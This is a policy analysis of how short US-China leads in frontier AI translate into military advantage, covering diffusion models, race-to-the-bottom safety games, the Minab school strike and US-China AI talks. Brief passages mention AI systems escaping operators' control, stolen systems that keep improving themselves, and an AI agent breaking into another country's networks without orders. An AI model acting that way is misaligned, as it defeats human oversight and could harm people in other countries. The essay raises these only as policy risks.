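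Software repairs made during a lead can outlast it. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Firefox's developers used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those bugs stayed fixed after a comparable model became available for download. Suppose a military repairs 100 flaws a month during a three-month lead, then replaces a fifth of its code every year. A year after the lead ends, about 240 of the 300 repairs would still protect code in use.

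Captured data and trained units can also outlast a lead. A force that uses a better model to sort recordings of enemy radar keeps the sorted recordings, and its personnel keep the skills they learned. Both need upkeep, because equipment changes and people move to other jobs.

If better analysis helps a government settle a crisis on favourable terms, that gain could outlast any other from the lead, because the settlement may hold long after the rival has an equal model. But the crisis has to come during the lead. If crises occur at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one is about 5% in a three-month lead and 19% in a thirteen-month one. A defender therefore can't count on a crisis coming while it is ahead, but an attacker can choose to start one then.

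Few leads last long enough to change major weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. A nine-month lead is less than a tenth of that time. It could improve the submarine's software or patrol planning, but would hardly change its hull. A greater concern in the paper is that an adversary might use AI to find weaknesses in such systems faster than anyone could modify them.

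A country can also use a lead to develop AI more slowly and safely, and what its researchers learn about safety would remain useful afterwards. However, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks developing AI this way would take many years. He writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

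### Whether a lead compounds

The arithmetic so far uses a fixed g, but a lead might grow if AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing "compounds into algorithmic advantage", because developers with more chips can run more experiments and use better models to build their successors. The company wants American policy to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the tighter controls it recommends on Chinese competitors.

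*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the argument. It describes a loop in which AI systems do more of the research, which produces better AI systems, which do still more. Progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, because the growing AI workforce then outweighs the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, and it slows down if r is below 1.

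In a simple version, software efficiency doubles r times whenever total past research doubles, and AI does all the research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 11% less time, and at r = 1.9 about 28% less. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A six-month lead would then be worth as much progress as five years at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, for example in cyberspace.

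They also describe reasons the loop might stall. The estimates of r rest on limited data. Researchers need chips for experiments, and it isn't clear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Some tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can take three months or more. The evidence on these obstacles is mixed, and Chan and colleagues conclude that automation hasn't yet raised productivity enough to start the loop.

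Diminishing returns could also bring weaker developers closer to the leader. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises a model by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson that compares a developer whose computing budget grows 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. The gap in how well their AI models predict text first widens, then shrinks, because extra spending buys less and less improvement while better chips and algorithms help both developers. The three researchers are unsure whether this holds when AI models learn from AI-generated data, as they could in AI-driven research, or when they compete directly against opponents, as they do in war.

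Rivals also learn from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas. It absorbs more when the gap is wide and less as the gap closes. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time divided by the original lag is

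(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the progress it gets from the leader divided by the progress it makes alone. A ratio of two requires a u of about 3.9, so the follower gets about 80% of its progress from the leader. Gan took the six and twelve months from a scenario and did not measure them. Still, the model explains why a lead might not run away: if the leader pulls ahead, the follower has more to copy. A leader that used its best models only internally and kept its methods secret would weaken this effect.

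For armed forces, faster AI research also makes slow fielding a bigger disadvantage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cautions that people and institutions may not speed up along with AI. If progress became ten times faster and a military still took seven months to field a model, its newest model would be as far behind as a model nearly six years old is today. Anthropic claims that a government can field a new capability "in weeks, not years", which the evidence supports for office software but not for command systems.

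Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a broader objection by asking how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. A model can help with all of these, but it can't produce shells without a factory. The compounding argument is therefore stronger for cyber operations, where most of the work is digital, than for a long war of attrition.

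Counting the lead in months also leaves out how many copies of a model each side can run. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing at nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months of research. With equal models, the side with more chips could run more AI researchers and, if needed, more AI workers for the military. Parrack suggests this advantage might fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls stopped working.

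### The adaptation buffer

Even if a lead doesn't compound, a country can use it to prepare for when others have the same capability. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this period an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can put protection in place.

Toner distinguishes between two policy aims. One is to control the frontier, where a developer needs a huge number of chips. The other is to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from dangerous users. The second gets harder every year because reaching a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. She therefore recommends using the delay to build defences instead of trying to prevent the spread indefinitely. For cyberattacks, her suggestions include training critical infrastructure operators, building defensive tools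 with the best models, and planning how to recover from a major attack.

Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying wide access to a capability, and analysts can do so by forecasting it earlier. If analysts forecast a capability three months before it first appears, and it spreads five months after that, defenders who start at the forecast have eight months to prepare instead of the five they would have if they waited for it to appear.

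Toner was writing about terrorists and other malicious users, not rival armed forces. A state with its own AI industry will usually get a capability sooner than those users, so the buffer against that state is shorter. She also warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why such leads close and new ones open. As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. They call this the access effect. The same improvements let a developer get better performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020),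 which applied them to training data.

The access effect can be very strong. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over roughly that period, the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for this task halved about every nine months. Together these trends make a dollar go about 3.6 times as far each year. A developer whose budget is k times smaller than the leader's reaches the leader's level after

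ln k / ln 3.6 years.

A developer with a tenth of the training budget would take about 22 months to match a frontier model. The measured lags between frontier models are much shorter, so leading Chinese developers must be spending more than a tenth as much on training, learning from other developers' work, or both.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the performance effect with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual. The large investor is the first to train a model with a new capability. After further improvements in efficiency, the company can do the same, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large investor has used those improvements to train a better model. The leader therefore keeps reaching new capabilities first, even though each one spreads.

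A lead of a few months is worth less when performance on a task is near its ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one hardly helps. Military transcription may soon reach a similar level. But even a small advantage can decide a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as jamming and avoiding jamming. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about financial trading and lawsuits. They add that a leader can use its best models to defend against weaker ones, but that this may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attack can be much easier than defence.

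### What withholding a model delays

Restricting an AI model lengthens defenders' lead only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Commey models four policies: keeping the AI model behind controlled access, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing them at once with safeguards, and publishing them at once with almost none. The main variables are how quickly attackers and defenders can act.

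| Variable | Meaning | Commey's illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| λ_S | rate at which sophisticated adversaries get an adequate substitute | 0.95 a year (average wait 1.05 years) |
| λ_D | the same rate for ordinary defenders | 0.70 a year (average wait 1.43 years) |
| μ | rate at which selected defenders put protection in place | 2.5 a year (average wait 0.4 years) |
| τ | length of the defenders' head start | chosen by the developer |
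| q | how much capability the model adds | 1.10 for adversaries, 0.95 for defenders |

Other variables cover how many defenders get the model, how much casual misuse publication allows, how much safeguards deter that misuse or hinder honest users, and how much lasting harm comes from weights that nobody can withdraw.

If a developer withholds a model, the chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). After one year that is 39% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Publishing the weights at the start would have given both groups access, so withholding them leaves a larger share of defenders than of adversaries without the capability. This alone doesn't justify publication, because opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get such a model and publication gives them nearly its full benefit.

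A head start works only if the selected defenders install protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. The probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

With Commey's values and a head start of twenty weeks, about what defenders had with Mythos Preview, the chance of success is 53%. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries three months, even a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

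Commey distinguishes release lag, substitution time and deployed effect, which arguments about restriction often confuse. The release lag is g in the fielded-lead formula. The substitution time is how long a particular group takes to get a model it can use for the task. The deployed effect is an attack carried out or a protection installed. Planners therefore can't tell from a measured release lag of four to seven months when a particular cyber unit will have a working substitute, or when its attacks will improve.

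Before claiming that restriction gains time, a developer should identify the groups it affects and every route each group has to a substitute. The developer should then estimate how much capability the restriction withholds from each group over a stated period, and say what protection defenders can install and by when. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured yet, including how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

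The model can't show which policy is best, because each of the four is best for some choice of values. With the illustrative values, a long head start for defenders does slightly better than publication with safeguards. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases when Commey tested a narrow range of values and in 32% when the range was wide. The model is more useful for identifying what a developer needs to find out. It also implies that withholding an AI model no longer limits a rival that already has an equal one, but may still deprive defenders of its use.

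### Planning choices and their costs

Planners can start by assuming a date by which the rival will have caught up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security measures mainly on what a model has been shown to do, because waiting for wide deployment could leave too little time. Suppose a model appears on 1 January. If the rival lags by four months and takes another two to field its own version, it will catch up on 1 July. If each step takes six months, it will catch up a year after release. Defenders should prepare for the earlier date, even though they may pay for countermeasures six months before they need them. But commanders who treat that date as certain may give up an advantage they still have.

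A military should be able to replace any model it uses. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* cites the June 2026 export order that made Anthropic withdraw two models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that another state's export decision can cut off that access. Commey suggests keeping a tested model on the organisation's own servers for emergencies. The organisation would then have to test, secure and update a second model, which will often be weaker than the first. Engineers may also have to avoid features that only one supplier offers.

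Shortening the tests increases the lead, but skipping them can reduce it if a serious fault goes unnoticed. Suppose that skipping some tests saves a month but risks a fault that would put the system out of use for six months. Skipping them saves time on average only if the chance of such a fault is below one in six. The acceptable chance is much lower if a fault could kill someone. Preparing tests in advance and allowing low-risk uses first are safer ways to save time, but they require a permanent testing staff and computers that may sit idle between releases.

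For most models, planners should prioritise protecting data and integration software over protecting weights. Competitors can often match a model within months, and the weights of an open-weight model aren't secret. A rival can't download a military's combat recordings, test results or the software that connects a model to the military's sensors. However, strict secrecy makes the data harder for the military's own engineers and allies to use.

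A military can gain a lead from a proprietary model that its rival can't yet match. If the rival needs eight months to obtain a comparable model and six more to field it, while the military needs seven months to field its own, the military has a seven-month lead in the field. If the rival steals the weights on the day of release, it fields the model one month before the military does. The loss could be greater if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that a stolen system could then keep getting better after the theft. They estimate that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer can't wait until it has such a model to start preparing them.

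A short lead is usually best used for defence, because defensive improvements can outlast the lead. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving cyber defenders strong models before attackers can get them. It warns that market incentives alone won't make organisations adopt the models in time, since unclear rules and distrust of AI can slow adoption. Anthropic's Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people repaired them, so a government that wants to benefit from a lead may need to pay for reviewers and maintainers as well as the model.

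Putting defence first also has military drawbacks. Repairing widely used software closes flaws that the country's own intelligence services might have exploited, and analysts who check repairs have less time to plan operations.

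## How short leads push militaries to race

In a race dynamic, each side moves faster or tests less because it expects the other to do the same. A military gains a month of fielded lead for every month it cuts from its own fielding delay, and testing is one of the easier steps to shorten. If the rival makes the same cut, the lead returns to what it was, but both sides now use less-tested systems.

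The political scientist John Herz named a related problem, the security dilemma, in 1950. A state that arms for its own protection alarms other states, which can't be sure it won't attack. They arm in response, and all the states may end up less secure. The problem is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when attack is easier than defence. AI models for cyber operations meet the first condition. A unit that downloads GLM-5.3 could use the same file to repair its own software or to break into someone else's.

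### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the pressure to cut safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

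A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as staying behind pays at least as well, so the most safety the leader can afford is

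s = Δ / e,

or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If copying narrows the gap to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The expected payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. If both teams took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. But neither team can achieve this alone. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.9, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.9.

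Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance determines each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and µ. Copying pushes capabilities closer together, which has the same effect as a smaller µ. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1:

| Spread of capabilities (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
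|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Public benchmarks and government evaluations give real competitors this kind of information. However, work by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to keep to a slower pace. Close rivals who can't see each other's capabilities may not realise how close they are, but they also can't check whether the other has kept a promise.

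The model has a single race with one winner, and a disaster hurts every team equally. It therefore fits systems that could start a war by mistake or escape their operators' control much better than it fits drones. An unreliable drone mainly endangers the force that flies it and the people nearby, so that force has its own reason to test the drone, whatever its rival does.

Racing can also reduce safety even if no one skips a test. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If new models arrive every two months instead of every four, researchers have half as long to study each one before the next appears.

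### When copying makes the prize smaller

Rapid copying also has an opposite effect, because a lead that lasts only a few months is worth less. In the Armstrong model, this lowers enmity (e), since losing to a rival matters less if the rival's advantage will soon disappear. If the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.125, safety stays at 0.8, but if enmity stays at 0.5, safety falls to 0.2. Copying therefore makes a race more dangerous only if it shrinks the gap by a larger proportion than it lowers enmity.

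Militaries have little reason to take risks to be first with a tool that drafts documents, because the prize is small and a rival can soon obtain an equal tool. The incentive is much stronger if leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI will speed up AI research and turn a lead of months into a permanent one. They then face a narrow gap and a large prize, which is the most dangerous combination in the model.

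*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further and argues that the fear of coming second can make the size of a catastrophe irrelevant. In a simplified version, coming first is worth W and coming second is worth L. A catastrophe that costs each side D happens with probability p, whoever comes first. The gain from coming first is then

(W − pD) − (L − pD) = W − L.

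If the danger stays the same when a side waits, and the rival will go ahead in any case, the catastrophe cancels out of the choice between racing and waiting, so even a much larger D wouldn't slow anyone down. The size of the catastrophe matters if an extra year of work lowers p, or if the rival would also wait.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a proposal to reduce what companies gain from winning the AI race by having them promise in advance to share extremely large profits. Armed forces have no obvious equivalent, since few governments would believe a rival's promise to share the benefits of military superiority.

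### Are the two militaries responding to each other?

American officials openly cite competition as a reason for speed, as Hegseth did in his January memorandum. The evidence from the PLA is less direct. Its researchers have studied how American forces use generative AI, but their studies don't show that the PLA has sped up a system or shortened a test in response.

Chinese commentators agree that more American export controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). However, this would be a response by companies to trade policy rather than by militaries to a short lead, and state media have an interest in portraying the restrictions as futile.

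The timing of adoption in China points to domestic causes. The PLA began to seek DeepSeek's models when many other Chinese state bodies were adopting them, ten months before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. In the United States, people want to spend less time on office work, managers need high user numbers and companies want government contracts, all of which favour fast adoption. Much of the adoption in both countries would have happened without a foreign rival.

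Competition better explains why officials accept extra risk, as Hegseth did when he judged delay more dangerous than imperfect alignment. A record of a military shortening a test because it believed its rival was about to field a similar system would prove a race dynamic, but neither the Pentagon nor the PLA has published one. The war in Ukraine has much clearer examples of action and reaction, such as the move to fibre-optic drones after jamming became widespread, but those armies were responding to losses at the front.

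Some analysts reject the term "arms race". Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI doesn't fit the usual academic definition, in which rivals build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. AI is also a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Companies develop most of it for civilian customers, and a new model may be used to write medical records as well as to plan attacks. Calling every release a move in an arms race exaggerates its military importance. The term may even cause a race, because officials who believe they are in one will see testing as lost time.

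People who use the term "arms race" can reply that some of the purchases are clearly for weapons or cyberattacks, and that two militaries can cut corners on safety without spending much more. Scharre also warned that perceptions of a race could lead competitors to field unsafe systems. The public evidence supports a race dynamic in how officials talk about risk, but it doesn't show a general arms race in AI.

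### The Minab school strike

In the most serious recent case that critics blame on military haste with AI, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The attack came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182, including 168 children.

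President Trump first blamed Iran without giving evidence, ProPublica noted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault and suggested outdated targeting data as a possible cause. American intelligence listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school there, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who didn't compare recent images with older ones had little reason to doubt the record.

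The military also overlooked a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder, which describes flaws in the target databases as well. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) lists ignored warnings, outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI among the causes given in press reports.

The AI system, Maven, made by the American company Palantir, lets personnel plan strikes in a single program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. It also cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline overstates them by mentioning only AI as a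 cause.

Semafor's sources blamed people and old data rather than AI. Both accounts can be true. If a database lists a school as a military site, software that relies on the database may recommend the school as a target, and an officer who relies on the software may approve it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 figures of about 60% accuracy for Maven and 84% for human analysts. These figures are old, and they don't explain the Minab strike if the error was already in the records.

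Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. Neither reply settles whether the software contributed to the strike, because software can work as designed on bad data, and a human can make the final decision without checking the evidence behind it.

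The pace of the campaign may have made such checks less likely, but it doesn't fully explain the failure. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, or about 340 a day. If comparing old and new images took an analyst an hour per target, 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts could have checked an average day's targets. The United States could have assigned that many.

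Other causes had little to do with a race against China. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Trump administration had also abandoned much of a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by mapping civilian sites. Critics of such plans had argued that extra reviews made forces less effective, according to Newswav. The immediate reason for haste was a war with Iran, which doesn't compete at the AI frontier.

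Investigators could attribute the deaths to racing only with evidence that fear of a rival getting ahead led the Pentagon to introduce Maven too early or weaken the checks on it. The full Pentagon inquiry might contain such evidence, but the department hadn't published its findings by 26 November. Some targeting experts want more automation, such as a program that compares each target with public maps and sends any discrepancy to a person. Such a check might have flagged the school and would have added very little time.

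### Testing floors

The two sides could limit a race by agreeing on a testing floor, a minimum set of tests that each completes before it fields a system. Adding even a modest floor to the Armstrong model can greatly reduce the chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If neither team may go below 0.5, the follower can no longer win by cutting its precautions further, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 40%.

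Each side would struggle to check that the other complies. Both governments can run the same tests on an open-weight model, since they can download the same file. But they can't inspect the modified version on the other's closed network, or the software that connects it to weapons. A floor would therefore be easier to verify for the models that companies release than for the systems that armed forces build with them.

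Six American companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under voluntary commitments they made to the White House in September, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments could reduce the pressure that American companies put on one another, but they do not apply to Chinese developers or to either military.

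### US-China talks in 2026

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed at a May summit to open AI talks, the first under the current American administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

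After a second summit in Washington that month, the US and China announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's networks without orders, a prompt warning through the incident channel might stop the victim from treating the accident as an attack.

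EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the U.S.-China alert channel, which incidents the governments would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the next talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither. The governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That could be a first step towards a shared minimum standard for testing, though it would not commit either government to adopting the other's methods.

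The third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, added little that anyone can confirm. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails. The Reuters account in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) mentioned no such agreement and reported few concrete results. The new American rule on chips took effect the same day.

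*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that distrust is a serious obstacle. However, a communication channel needs less trust than a limit on weapons. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before they face an emergency. The announced measures could make an accident less dangerous without slowing the competition that makes accidents more likely, because none of them limits how fast either military fields AI.

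### Pauses by companies

Developers can also slow down on their own. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

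The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of its length. One likely reason is that other developers keep advancing the frontier. For the same reason, the pause probably shortens the United States' lead over China only slightly. If every American developer stopped for six weeks and Chinese developers continued at full speed, a lead of four to eight months could shrink by up to about six weeks. The pause may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to fix security weaknesses that would let a rival steal the model.

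A longer slowdown would require competitors to join in. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full racing. The danger grows as the leading firm's capability rises further above a safety threshold, and advances in safety research raise that threshold. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can settle into either racing or pausing, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research makes pausing more likely. But even if safety research advanced almost as fast as AI could, firms that expected each other to race might still race.
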